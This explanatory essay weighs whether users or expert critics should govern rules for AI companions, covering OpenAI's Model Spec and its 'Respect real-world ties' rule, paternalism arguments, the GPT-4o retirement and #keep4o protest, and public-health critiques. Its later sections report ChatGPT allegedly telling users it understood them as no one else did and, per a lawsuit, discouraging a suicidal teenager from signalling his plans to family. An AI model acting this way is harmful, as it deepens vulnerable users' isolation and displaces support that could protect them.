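# Whose judgment should govern rules for AI companionship: users or expert critics?

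## AI companions and the documents that set their behavior

An AI companion is an AI system that a person uses for friendship, romance or emotional support. It can be an app built for the purpose or a general assistant such as ChatGPT, which the person may have first used for something else. Many users report that the relationship helps them, while clinicians, researchers and campaigners warn that it can deepen isolation or dependence. Both groups want a say in how these systems behave. The companies that build the models currently write most of the rules, within whatever limits governments set.

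### Dedicated apps and general assistants

Dedicated apps such as Replika and Character.AI sell a relationship with a character that the user picks or designs. Companion features are design choices that support such a relationship, such as a stable persona, some memory of past talks, expressed affection and romantic role-play. General assistants have some of these features for other reasons. Memory saves users from explaining their job or allergies again, and a warm tone makes most answers more pleasant to read. Someone who talks to a general assistant every night can still come to see it as a companion. Such users protested when OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, withdrew a model called GPT-4o in August 2025.

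Someone who downloads Replika is looking for a companion, whereas a ChatGPT user may come to treat the chatbot as one without having planned to. The rules differ too, because a small companion app often runs on a model rented from a larger company and adds its own rules to that company's.

Estimates of how common AI companionship is depend a good deal on what researchers count. Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that studies children's media, surveyed 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 in spring 2025 for its report *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs*. It found that 72% had tried an AI companion at least once and that 52% used one a few times a month or more. The share is much smaller when researchers count messages instead of people. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, also from 2025, Aaron Chatterji and colleagues sorted a large sample of ChatGPT messages by topic and put 1.9% under relationships and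 personal reflection and another 0.4% under games and role-play.

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of the people using ChatGPT in a given week showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. With roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, that comes to about 1.2 million people. The estimate covers only possible cases of what OpenAI calls "emotional reliance", meaning unhealthy attachment that could replace real-world support or interfere with daily life, so it doesn't include everyone who uses ChatGPT for company.

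### What a model specification is

A model specification is a published document in which a company states how its AI models should behave. OpenAI published the first version of its Model Spec in 2024 and has revised it many times since. The October 27, 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) contains general aims, then a long series of instructions to the model, many with sample conversations that show an acceptable reply beside an unacceptable one.

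The Spec describes how OpenAI intends its models to behave, but the models do not always comply. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) explains that the company usually writes the document to run zero to three months ahead of its models' actual behavior, and that training can fail to teach a rule or can teach something that contradicts it. The Spec also leaves out much of the product around the model, such as the memory feature. When OpenAI permanently retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026 (*Model Release Notes*), some users lost a companion because of a product decision that no amendment to the Spec would have prevented.

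Every instruction in the Spec, and every instruction the model receives during a conversation, has a level of authority. When two instructions conflict, the model should follow the one with more authority.

| Level | Who gives instructions at this level | Who can set them aside | An example from the October 2025 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI, only through the Spec and its detailed policies | Nobody, in any conversation | "Respect real-world ties" |
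| System | OpenAI, through the Spec or through messages it adds to a conversation | OpenAI | Speak only in the preset voice |
| Developer | Companies that build on OpenAI's models; OpenAI supplies some defaults | Developers can replace the defaults | Give medical or legal information without definitive advice |
| User | The person in the conversation; OpenAI supplies some defaults | Users and developers, if they do so explicitly | Do not lie |
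| Guideline | OpenAI | Users and developers, even by tone or context | Sound like a colleague |

A default is a behavior the model shows unless a developer or user asks for something else. An implicit request is enough to override a guideline-level default. If a user asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate, for example, OpenAI counts that as permission to swear. Overriding a user-level default takes an explicit request, because OpenAI does not want a hint to make the model less honest, for instance. Neither users nor developers can override a root-level rule, so an adult who says they understand and accept the risk and want the rule turned off for one conversation should get the same answer as someone who never asked.

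The level therefore matters to a user at least as much as the wording. As a guideline, "do not act like a romantic partner" would mean little more than that the model waits for the user to bring up romance. At root level, the same words would end romantic companionship on every product that runs on OpenAI's models, including other firms' companion apps, because neither users nor developers can override root rules. OpenAI otherwise gives developers wide latitude, on the theory that an app with needlessly strict rules will lose customers to a looser one. But competition among apps that use OpenAI's models cannot correct a root rule, because the rule binds all of them.

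The company is aware that root-level rules take choices away from users and developers. It says it imposes them only where it believes the whole range of users and developers needs them, and that they mostly prohibit contributing to catastrophic risks, causing direct physical harm, breaking the law or undermining the order of authority.

OpenAI says any employee may comment on the document or propose changes, and dozens have written parts of it. A broad group from different functions gives final approval, and the post lists research, engineering, product, safety, policy, legal and communications among those that weigh in. People outside the company can send feedback or publish criticism, and OpenAI has surveyed members of the public about model behavior. The company credits many changes to public feedback, but it does not describe any outside body that must approve them.

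### A worked example: "Respect real-world ties"

The October 27, 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec added a root-level section called "Respect real-world ties". Its central rule bars the model from any relationship that weakens a person's "capacity or desire for meaningful human interactions" and ties with other people. The section also bars the model from escalating emotional closeness on its own initiative, whether through undue familiarity or by flirting first. That month, OpenAI also announced that it had worked with more than 170 mental health experts on how ChatGPT responds to distress (*Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, 2025).

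OpenAI illustrates the section with four short conversations. In one, a user confesses to developing romantic feelings for the model and asks whether that is okay. In the approved reply, the model thanks the user, calls a sense of closeness natural after many meaningful conversations, and says the feelings are fine as long as they don't harm the user's real-life relationships or lead the user to withdraw from what matters. In the rejected reply, the model claims to feel a special connection too and says it sees the user as others never could. OpenAI faults this reply for mirroring the user's emotion and suggesting an exclusive bond.

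The other samples take the same approach. When a user feels like giving up on friends who never understand, the model may sympathize and say that a short break can be okay, but it should not encourage the user to rely on it instead. When a user asks whether to break up with a boyfriend, the model should help them think and leave the decision to them. When a user says only that they are a little lonely tonight, the model can offer to talk about it or about something else, but it should not say it wishes it could hold them.

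A person who wants a devoted companion can still get a fair amount under this text. The model can talk with them every evening and stay kind throughout. By default it should sound "like a colleague, rather than a close personal friend", but this is a guideline, and OpenAI adds that the model should not assume closeness "unless instructed otherwise", so a user can ask it to talk like a friend. In another sample, a user tells the model that it is their favorite AI, and OpenAI prefers the reply that accepts the compliment warmly to the one that explains that favorites mean little to a language model.

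The user cannot get jealous or exclusive devotion from the model. The model should not tell users that it understands them better than their friends do, encourage them to drop those friends, or turn a remark about loneliness into a love scene. Neither custom instructions nor a companion app's settings can change this.

The text does not clearly settle an intermediate case, in which a user explicitly asks for a role-play partner who says "I love you" back. The rule against escalation concerns what the model starts, and here the user has started it. The instruction not to pretend to have feelings has only user-level authority, so an explicit request can override it. However, the rejected reply to the romantic confession fails partly because it mirrors the user's emotion. The answer then depends largely on the central sentence, which forbids relationships based on their effect on the person.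 The model is poorly placed to judge that effect because it sees only the conversation and perhaps some stored memories. As OpenAI concedes about models in general, it rarely knows the user's full situation. A happily married person and someone who has withdrawn from other people could send identical requests.

The section also fits loosely with OpenAI's account of what root level is for. A relationship that weakens someone's wish for human company is not a catastrophe in the Spec's sense or a direct physical injury, and for adults in most places it is legal. OpenAI wrote "mostly" in that account, so the section doesn't contradict it, but the rule's rank has to be justified by something other than the reasons listed there.

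### Later versions

OpenAI has revised the Spec at least three times since. In December 2025 it added principles for users aged 13 to 17, and OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) states that the existing principles still apply to both adults and teenagers. In August 2026 it tightened the rules on relationships for teenagers. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens and will auto-enrol under-18s* reports that with these users the model should not use romantic language, call itself a friend or suggest that it has feelings. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says that the company automatically moves people into the teenage version if they say they are teenagers or if its system estimates that they are under 18.

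On October 29, 2026, OpenAI made a much larger revision, reorganizing the whole document around five values. Under these, the model should be faithful to what people intend, keep harm to a minimum, be honest and open, support people's agency and show care. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that more capable models need good judgment in situations their instructions do not address. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists new defaults on supporting human agency and following social norms. The revision removed most of the style rules, as Constantin (2026) also reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*. The old style rules had included the colleague-like tone.

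In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old text with the new and found the order of authority fundamentally unchanged, with the Spec still the only source of root-level instructions. That does not establish that "Respect real-world ties" kept its wording and rank. The worked example above is sound for the October 2025 text, but anyone who wants to know what ChatGPT should do today has to check the example against the newer text.

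Mowshowitz found that OpenAI had moved one rule, its instruction on controlling the side effects of the model's actions, from root level down to user level. So although no one in a conversation can change a root-level rule, OpenAI can demote it at any time.

### Soft and hard paternalism

Paternalism means limiting a person's choices for their own good without their consent. OpenAI says it keeps as many instructions as possible at guideline level partly to avoid being paternalistic.

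Philosophers distinguish soft paternalism from hard paternalism. Soft paternalism protects people whose choice is uninformed or not voluntary. The standard example comes from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), in which a bystander pulls back a man who is about to step onto an unsafe bridge because there is no time to warn him. Mill saw no real loss of liberty in this, since the man does not want to fall into the river. Hard paternalism overrides a choice that is both informed and voluntary. An example would be holding the man back even though he knows the bridge is unsafe and has his reasons for crossing anyway.

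OpenAI's Model Spec contains a fairly clear case of soft paternalism. A user who has not slept for two nights feels close to universal truths and wants the cheapest flight to Iceland tomorrow. The approved reply suggests rest and a talk with a professional or someone the user trusts, and it offers no flights. Most people would want a friend to do the same, since there is a good chance that lack of sleep is behind the plan.

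A forty-year-old who has read about emotional dependence and thought it over may still want an AI partner that professes exclusive devotion. The rule "Respect real-world ties" makes no exception for this person, and refusing the request for their own good would be hard paternalism.

OpenAI's rule may not be paternalistic at all, since this user can still go to an app that runs on another company's model. The charge is more serious when a government writes the rule, because a law that covered every app would leave no alternative. OpenAI also has reasons unrelated to the user's welfare. The Spec's opening goals include protecting the company from "legal and reputational harm". A rule that exists to avoid lawsuits may restrict the user just as much, but its defenders would have to justify it on grounds other than the user's welfare.

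It is harder to agree on which side of the line a given user falls. Someone who thinks companion features themselves produce the wish for more companionship will see the forty-year-old's choice as less than voluntary and call the rule soft, while the forty-year-old will call it hard and may find the suggestion insulting. The answer depends on evidence about how companions affect judgment and on who has the burden of proof, so nobody can settle it by definition.

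In a passage of the October 2026 version that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI also warns that a model risks "paternalism or worse" if it privately decides what someone "really" wants. The model may help users reflect, but it should not treat its forecast of what they would decide as a decision they have made. This limits the model's judgment during a conversation, but not OpenAI's judgment when it writes a root-level rule in advance for everybody.

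### Legitimacy, and the power to be heard, advise, veto or decide

People can accept a rule they disagree with if they think it has legitimacy, the standing that gives them a reason to follow it. Political scientists including Fritz Scharpf and Vivien Schmidt trace legitimacy to three sources: who had a say, how fair the process was, and how good the results are.

A critic could attack "Respect real-world ties" on any of these grounds, and each would need a different answer. Evidence that the rule reduces loneliness would not address the complaint that no companion user took part in approving it. If the complaint is that the rule makes lonely people lonelier, consulting more of them beforehand might have exposed the problem sooner, but it would not have made the rule a good one. OpenAI can defend its process by pointing to a public text and change log, which is more than many companies offer,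 though a critic can reply that the final approval happens in private.

"Having a say" is itself vague, and arguments about AI companions often go wrong by leaving it so. A group may hold any of four powers:

- To be heard: the group can state its view, and the rule-maker need not respond.
- To advise: the rule-maker asks for the group's view and considers it before acting, but may reject it.
- To veto: the group can stop a rule, though it cannot write one.
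- To decide: the group has the final word on what the rule is.

OpenAI's process lets the general public give its views, and some professionals advise. For example, OpenAI reports that the American Psychological Association reviewed an early draft of the company's principles for teenagers. OpenAI's staff make the decisions, and the company describes no outside group with a veto.

Users can decide only within their own conversations, and only where the Spec sets a default. They can switch off a default even if they had no part in writing it. They cannot switch off a root-level rule and can only give their views on it. Users can therefore demand control without demanding to write the rules. If OpenAI moved "Respect real-world ties" from root to user level, as it did with the rule on side effects, each adult could ask for something else without any change to the section's wording.

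## The case for letting users decide

Adults choose their friends without a clinician's approval, and people who want users to decide about AI companions ask for much the same treatment. They argue that if an informed adult wants a companion with a certain manner, that person's judgment should prevail over that of people who think the choice unwise. The position covers only adults, and only choices that mainly affect the person making them. Its supporters want users to control their own conversations, not the rules for everyone.

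Four arguments support it. They rest on different premises, so evidence that defeats one may leave the others standing.

### What users know about their own lives

Mill argues in *On Liberty* that ordinary people have far better means of knowing their own feelings and circumstances than anyone else has. Outsiders, he writes, have to work from general presumptions, which may be wrong and, even when right, "are as likely as not to be misapplied to individual cases".

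A root-level rule about companionship is a general presumption of this kind. Suppose a nurse comes home from a night shift when all her friends are asleep. She has a fair idea of what she would do without an AI companion, perhaps ring her sister or watch television alone. A psychologist who has studied a thousand companion users knows what happens on average, but not which of these the nurse would do. The alternative matters because a companion that is worse than a close friend may still be better than what a particular person would otherwise have.

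Mill allows outsiders to offer advice, even when it is unwelcome. If a man about to cross an unsafe bridge might fall but is not certain to, Mill thinks a bystander should warn him and then let him cross, unless he is a child, delirious or too agitated to think. Mill also approves of laws that require warning labels on poisons, since any buyer would want to know what is in the bottle. For AI companions, the equivalent would be a duty to tell adults about known risks and then leave the decision to them.

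The argument is weaker on long-term effects. People know how they feel after an evening's conversation better than they know what a year of such evenings does to them. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected in the 1960s that Mill was too optimistic about people's judgment of their own interests, and pointed to passing desires, inner compulsion and subtle manipulation by others. Mill himself thought liquor dealers' interest in promoting drunkenness was "a real evil" that justified restricting the dealers. He left open whether the law may punish people for making a living by encouraging a vice that others are free to practice. A company that sells companionship by subscription is in a similar position. Mill's reasoning therefore leaves some room to regulate how a company promotes attachment, even if the adult who wants the attachment should be left alone.

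### Authority to make mistakes

Mill's argument would be much weaker if experts really did know better. The American philosopher Joel Feinberg offered an argument that avoids this weakness. In *Autonomy, Sovereignty and Privacy* (1983), he points out that the word "autonomy" first described states that made their own laws and ran their own affairs. A badly run country still has the right to run itself, so a neighbor with better economists may give it advice but may not take over its treasury.

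Feinberg gives competent adults the same standing over their own lives. Malm (2005) explains in *Feinberg's Anti-Paternalism and the Balancing Strategy* that, on this view, it makes no difference how large the harm is or how little coercion would prevent it, because sovereignty is "an all or nothing concept". A forty-year-old who wants an AI partner that professes exclusive devotion does not have to show that the relationship will go well.

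The choice does have to be voluntary enough. Richard Arneson notes in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* that Feinberg always accepts harm to self as a good reason to interfere when the conduct is "less than substantially voluntary". This creates an awkward cutoff. If two people are in almost the same state of mind, but one is just below the threshold and the other just above it, the law could protect the first from a fairly minor harm but would have to let the second ruin themselves.

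Feinberg was also writing about criminal law. He defends a right against a state that threatens punishment, and applying that right to a company whose model declines to say "I love you" requires a further argument.

### Who pays for a bad restriction

Mill also held that in personal matters "the decision ought to rest with those who are to abide the consequences". If OpenAI forbids something harmless, the people who wanted it lose a comfort, while the critic who recommended the ban loses nothing and may never hear about their loss. If OpenAI permits something harmful, the harm may lead to a lawsuit or news coverage. Even honest, well-informed advisers will tend to recommend too many restrictions, because they face consequences only for allowing too much.

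Users also suffer most of the harm when a company wrongly permits something, and their families suffer some of it. This gives users a reason to choose carefully, but care helps only if they can foresee the harm. The argument is stronger as a demand that rule-makers look for the harm restrictions do as well as the harm companions do, for example by asking people who lost a companion how they got on afterward.

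### The insult of being overruled

Suppose a woman says an AI companion got her through a bad year, and a stranger replies that she has misunderstood her own experience. Even if the stranger is right, she has reason to feel insulted. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) quotes a post by a protester who compared OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o to a tyrannical parent pulling away a child's plate: "No, you don't know what you want. I know what you want!"

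The insult is worse when critics treat the protest as a symptom. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* reports that one critic of the model, Terre, saw the passion of the movement to save GPT-4o as evidence that the model had catered to people's preferences so well that it shaped their behavior. That may be true of some users. But if users' contentment and their anger both count as evidence that the model has captured them, nothing they say could count against the theory.

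A model can disagree with users without insulting them. In August 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company planned to "treat adult users like adults". TechRadar's *Sam Altman is 'uneasy' about the way people use ChatGPT* reports that this would sometimes include pushing back on them. When a model tells someone that they seem to be leaning on it too much, they can answer and possibly change what it does, but no answer can change what it does under a root-level rule.

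This is the easiest of the four arguments to outweigh. Someone who has not slept for two nights may feel insulted when told to rest, but the advice is still good.

### GPT-4o: removal, return and retirement

The dispute over GPT-4o spread all four arguments among people who had mostly never read Mill or Feinberg. GPT-4o had been the default model for most ChatGPT users. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, it removed GPT-4o and seven other models from ChatGPT, and old conversations reopened in the nearest GPT-5 equivalent. Willison (2025) pointed out in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that OpenAI gave consumers no transition period. Developers could still reach the old models through the API, the interface that lets other software use them.

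OpenAI had wanted to simplify a confusing menu of models. Some users complained that their work routines had broken, while others described a personal loss. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes whose author said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety, depression and some of the darkest periods of their life.

Altman gave way within a day, writing on Reddit on August 8 that GPT-4o would return for subscribers and that OpenAI would watch usage to decide how long to support it. On August 12 he announced that it was back for all paid users and promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever retired it. Free users did not get it back. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, called not continuing to offer it "a miss", according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI to keep 4o model after user backlash* (2025). He also said consumers needed some of the predictability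 OpenAI already gave its enterprise customers, as Windows Central's *OpenAI pulling GPT-4o from ChatGPT felt like a free hit* reports.

The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) says that in late September users found ChatGPT silently passing some of their GPT-4o conversations to a different "safety" model, and that Turley then described this as an effort to strengthen safeguards. If that account is right, this was more clearly paternalistic than the August removal, because OpenAI was overriding the choice of people who had selected GPT-4o by name. In October Altman promised a ChatGPT that would act more like a friend if the user wanted that. Fortune (2025) quotes him as saying that OpenAI would let adults pursue their long-term goals "without being paternalistic". According to the press release, he also said on an October 29 livestream that there were no plans to retire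 GPT-4o.

On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. The company said it had brought the model back because some subscribers needed more time to move their work and preferred its warmth. It had since used that feedback in GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users choose a "Friendly" style and adjust warmth and enthusiasm. OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day and that retiring it would let the company concentrate on the models most people use. It did not give safety as a reason, although it already faced lawsuits over the model.

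The movement reasonably called the 0.1% figure misleading, because most ChatGPT users were on the free plan and could not choose GPT-4o. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, took OpenAI to mean 0.1% of roughly 100 million daily users, or about 100,000 people. The movement assumed a base of 800 million, or 800,000 people. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025) put the number of paying subscribers at about 5 million in August 2025. The two estimates are therefore 2% and 16% of the people who could have chosen the model, though both percentages are probably somewhat high because OpenAI has likely gained subscribers since then. Even 2% is a small minority, but it is twenty times the share that OpenAI published.

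Small (2026) reports in *OpenAI Just Killed the ChatGPT Model* that more than 21,000 people signed a petition to save GPT-4o. The movement threatened mass cancellations and demanded continued access, an apology and the release of the model's weights, the learned numbers that anyone with suitable hardware could use to run it. OpenAI still retired the model on February 13, fifteen days after the announcement. Business, enterprise and education customers kept GPT-4o inside their custom versions of ChatGPT until April 3, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

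Some users tried to rebuild their companions through the API, but OpenAI plans to shut down the last standard versions of GPT-4o there too, on January 14, 2027. The campaign to save the model was still going in October 2026, when the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位) covered it in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (roughly, "Eight months after its removal, the campaign to save GPT-4o is somehow still going").

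### What the August protest was about

Huiqian Lai, a researcher at Syracuse University, studied the first wave of protest. Lai collected the English-language posts on X that used the hashtag #keep4o between August 6 and 14, 2025, a total of 1,482 posts from 381 accounts. Two researchers read all the posts, developed ten categories from them, and then independently marked which categories each post fit. About 13% of the posts expressed practical dependence on GPT-4o, such as using it as a partner in a creative business. About 27% expressed attachment to it as a companion, and 6% expressed both. In all, 41% of the posts fit at least one of the ten categories.

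Lai then tested whether people who wrote about losing a choice were more likely to protest in terms of rights. For this part, a program searched the posts for set phrases and scored language about lost choice from 0 to 3. A complaint about a sudden change scored 1, a statement that users could not choose scored 2, and language of force ("forced", "dictated") scored 3. The program also flagged posts that used language of rights and consent, and posts that used language of grief, friendship or betrayal.

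Rights language appeared in 27.7% of the posts that mentioned lost choice in any way and in 14.9% of the others, a ratio of 1.85 (95% confidence interval 1.28 to 2.68). When Lai counted only posts that scored 2 or 3 as mentioning lost choice, the ratio was 2.05 (1.42 to 2.97). Grief language showed no clear link to lost choice, with a ratio of 1.12 (0.64 to 1.96) on the stricter count.

| Score for lost choice | Posts | Posts with rights language | Posts with grief language |
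|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 1,410 | 14.9% | 13.6% |
| 2 | 41 | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| 3 | 31 | 51.6% | 12.9% |

The difference on the stricter count comes entirely from the last row, where 16 of 31 posts used rights language. Lai calls this pattern suggestive and does not claim that losing a choice caused the rights-based protest.

Another reason for caution is that a single phrase could count toward both measures. Lai tried to keep the phrase lists separate, but gives "removed without consent" as an example of the language of force and "consent" as an example of the language of rights. Ten accounts also wrote 28% of the posts, so many of the posts are not independent of one another. The program missed about nine in ten of the posts that human readers had marked as mentioning lost choice. Lai's accuracy figures imply that the readers found some such complaint in roughly 45% of posts, while the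 program found it in fewer than 6%. The complaint was therefore far more common than in the program's count, but the statistical test covers only its bluntest versions.

Everyone in the study was already posting under the hashtag, so it cannot show how many ChatGPT users minded losing GPT-4o. It also cannot show that a user whose agency is violated is twice as likely to join the resistance, although the movement later cited it as proof of that. The study covers only nine days, a small part of the protest. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI retires GPT-4o model* reports that Lai gathered a larger pool of over 40,000 posts, running to October.

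The study does show, mostly through the researchers' own reading of the posts, that many protesters objected to having no choice as well as to losing something they liked. A better replacement would have addressed only the loss.

### Choices that affect everyone

Mill and Feinberg both limit their arguments to choices that mainly affect the person choosing. Those arguments therefore don't cover OpenAI's decisions about which model answers hundreds of millions of people by default or whether to stop running a model. People who loved GPT-4o may have been the best judges of how to spend their own time, but that gave them no authority to decide for other users, some of whom disliked the model's manner. When Altman promised a warmer GPT-5, he said he hoped it would be "not as annoying (to most users) as GPT-4o".

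Supporters of user choice can reply that OpenAI should offer options, so that users don't have to agree on a single default. OpenAI did this for six months, when subscribers could pick GPT-4o from a menu and everyone else got GPT-5. It still does something similar for organizations, which can switch on selected older models for a limited transition period, according to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*.

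Offering more options has drawbacks, however. Willison thought the old menu was notoriously bad, and that it led many people to stay with GPT-4o without finding out what newer models could do. Each extra model also takes up hardware. When Altman restored the older models in August, he limited GPT-4.5 to the most expensive plan because "it costs a lot of GPUs". And an option helps only if it preserves what the person cared about. One user in Lai's sample wrote of a companion named Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," so a warmth setting on another model would not be enough for that user.

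The reply is stronger for rules of conversation than for retired models, because one model can follow different instructions for different people. If OpenAI let adults switch off "Respect real-world ties", users who left it on would see no change in their own conversations. Someone would still have to choose the default and find a way to keep children from changing it. But the effect on other users is a weak reason to stop adults from switching such a rule off.

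### The difference between non-interference and supply

Feinberg's right forbids others to stop a competent adult from doing something, but it does not oblige anyone to provide the means. For example, a publisher that lets a novel go out of print disappoints its readers but does not violate their freedom to read.

"I want to be able to pick who I talk to," wrote another of Lai's protesters, calling this a basic right. Such a right plausibly protects people from interference with their choice, but the freedom to choose friends has never included a right to make them stay. A right to keep the chosen companion available would require OpenAI to devote staff and hardware to one person's choice for as long as that person wanted.

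Mill argued that a ban on selling a product wrongs the buyer, even if the law is aimed at the seller. A government that barred every company from offering romantic AI companions would therefore be interfering with the adults who want them. OpenAI's root-level rule is closer to a publisher's decision about what to publish, as long as users can find a comparable companion that runs on another company's model.

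The movement has tried to close the gap between the two kinds of claim by calling GPT-4o "a public utility, not just a private asset". Governments make electricity companies serve everyone because people need electricity and have few other ways to get it. The movement would have to show a similar need, rather than rely on respect for people's choices, and some of its members try to by describing the model as an accessibility aid.

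Its other proposal is to release the weights. In October 2026 a supporter who posts as BlueBeba asked for the finished model without its training data or methods. According to 量子位, he compared this to keeping a cooked dish without asking for the recipe. OpenAI would not have to keep running the model. Companies almost never delete the models they retire, so they often still have them, according to Caswell's *Where do old AI models go when they die?* (2026). Releasing the weights would cost OpenAI much less than permanent service, but supporters would still be asking the company to supply the model. OpenAI also could not recall the copies if the model's critics turned out to be right.

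### What users can still claim

Most of the case for letting users decide still applies when the rules come from a government. To justify a law that kept informed adults from having AI partners, a government would need evidence that their choices were not really voluntary or that other people were suffering serious harm.

Users cannot claim a right to a particular feature, but they can insist that a company treat their accounts of their own lives as evidence and explain why it needs a fixed rule rather than a default they can switch off. OpenAI has more to explain than most companies because it has publicly promised to treat adults as adults.

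When a company retires a model, users have little claim to keep it but a good claim to reasonable notice. Mill wrote that someone who encourages others to rely on them, by promise or by conduct, takes on obligations that "may possibly be overruled, but cannot be ignored". OpenAI had sold subscriptions to a model with a warm manner and promised plenty of notice before retiring it, but gave fifteen days. Its business customers had seven weeks longer. Platformer had argued in August 2025 that people deserve at least several months. OpenAI now promises developers at least six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires less, though it gave only three months for the last API versions of GPT-4o.

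A person who talks to a model every night arguably needs at least as much time to prepare for its retirement as a software firm does. Lai also recommends archives, optional access to older models and ways to carry parts of a relationship over to a new model. OpenAI could offer most of these without running GPT-4o forever.

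## The case for following expert critics

Expert critics are clinicians, researchers, advocates and officials who judge companion features from professional knowledge rather than as users. People who would give these critics more weight than users in setting the rules mostly accept that users know how a conversation felt and usually why they wanted it. But they think this is the wrong kind of knowledge for judging a product that hundreds of millions of people use, some of them in crisis.

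### Harms that users are badly placed to notice

Patients who took the painkiller Vioxx had good reason to like it, since it eased their arthritis and was gentler on the stomach than older drugs. Its maker, Merck, withdrew it in 2004 after a placebo-controlled trial of about 2,600 people. Patients on Vioxx had about 1.5 heart attacks, strokes and similar events per hundred people per year, compared with 0.8 for those on the placebo. Patients could not have learned this from their own cases, because most had no heart attack and those who did could not tell whether they would have had one anyway.

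An AI companion could do slow harm in the same way. A man who sees his friends a little less each month can attribute this to a new job, a move or small children. To find out how much of the change the companion caused, someone has to compare many users with similar people who don't use one.

Users can also miss harms simply because they are rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that about 0.15% of the people using ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Among 800 million users, that is about 1.2 million people, yet someone who knows a hundred other users, picked at random, has only about a 14% chance of knowing one of them. A product can therefore look safe to nearly everyone who uses it while its maker constantly deals with people in danger, though the figure does not show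 that ChatGPT made anyone suicidal.

Sometimes the harm also changes what the person reports. In *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe puzzling emails that Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders began to receive in March 2025. The senders said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe to them. The emails praised the product highly, but they turned out to be one of the first signs that it was destabilizing some of its users.

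The people with the worst outcomes send no feedback. The users who campaigned to save GPT-4o, for example, could not include anyone who had died or was too ill to write. If anyone speaks for those people, it is their relatives and the clinicians who treated them.

### Companions as a public-health problem

Brookings' *Why AI companions need public health regulation, not tech oversight* (2025) argues that governments should not rely on users' satisfaction to judge whether AI companions are safe, just as they do not for medicines. In the United States, a new drug goes through laboratory, animal and human testing and takes about nine years to reach the market, while a medical device takes about seven. The Food and Drug Administration can also withdraw a product that later proves unsafe. Chatbots that millions of people confide in need none of this testing because regulators treat them as information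 technology.

Noam Shazeer, a co-founder of Character.AI, saw the difference as a commercial opportunity. *Counterfeit Companionship* (Claypool, 2026), a report for the American consumer group Public Citizen, quotes him as saying that a chatbot doctor would have to launch slowly because it might give false information. He said chatbot friends could launch fast because "It's just entertainment".

Brookings bases its argument on three harms: missing safeguards, designs that keep people talking, and the loss of relationships with other people. It concludes that governments should keep minors away from AI companions and remove addictive features. But the comparison with medicine supports the demand for testing better than it supports a ban. Regulators approve some drugs with deadly side effects because the benefits are large enough, and they rely on trials to measure both. Brookings concedes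 that studies of harm from companions are only starting to appear. Medicines also claim to treat something, which most companion apps do not. Novels, pubs and dating agencies make no such claim either, and they need no trial beforehand even though any of them can make a lonely person's life worse.

Claypool extends the case to adults. He points out that loneliness, at least in the short term, prompts people to seek company, so a person who uses a product to soothe it may feel better while becoming more isolated. He accepts that research showing some benefit for some users "should not be dismissed outright", but he thinks relief from loneliness is a poor measure of success. He calls companions "unsafe and defective" as substitutes for human relationships, especially for children.

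If he is right, a user who reports feeling less lonely has not shown that the companion helped. But feeling less lonely is not evidence of harm either, so critics need separate evidence that users withdraw from other people.

Claypool also cites a Harvard case study of Replika, which reports that the company's internal research found its heavy users tended to be struggling. These were people who had talked to a companion often and over a long period, and for whom it was a large part of daily life. Some had bipolar disorder, trauma or a terminal illness, and others had divorced or lost a job. Replika considered becoming a mental health app but decided against it. Its founder, Eugenia Kuyda, mentioned the "health and PR risks of catering to people on the edge". Those people were already among its best customers, so the company avoided the duties of a health product while the risk remained.

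Professional bodies have concentrated on young people. Brookings reports that the American Psychological Association warned that teenagers' relationships with chatbots could displace or interfere with healthy social development. Claypool says that the association and the Jed Foundation, a suicide-prevention charity, recommend against teenagers using AI companions. That recommendation is stronger than a warning about possible effects, but neither covers adults.

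### What the lawsuits allege and what courts have decided

Claypool lists eleven suicides that families or reporters have linked to AI companions or to general assistants used as companions. Eight of the eleven people used ChatGPT, and seven were adults. A rule covering only dedicated companion apps would therefore have missed most of these deaths, as would a rule covering only minors.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died in April 2025 after months of talking to ChatGPT about schoolwork, his private life and suicide. He wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plans in view so that someone would find it and stop him. According to his family's complaint, ChatGPT told him not to and added, "Let's make this space the first place where someone actually sees you." This is an extreme case of a chatbot offering itself in place of a person's family, which OpenAI later banned in "Respect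 real-world ties".

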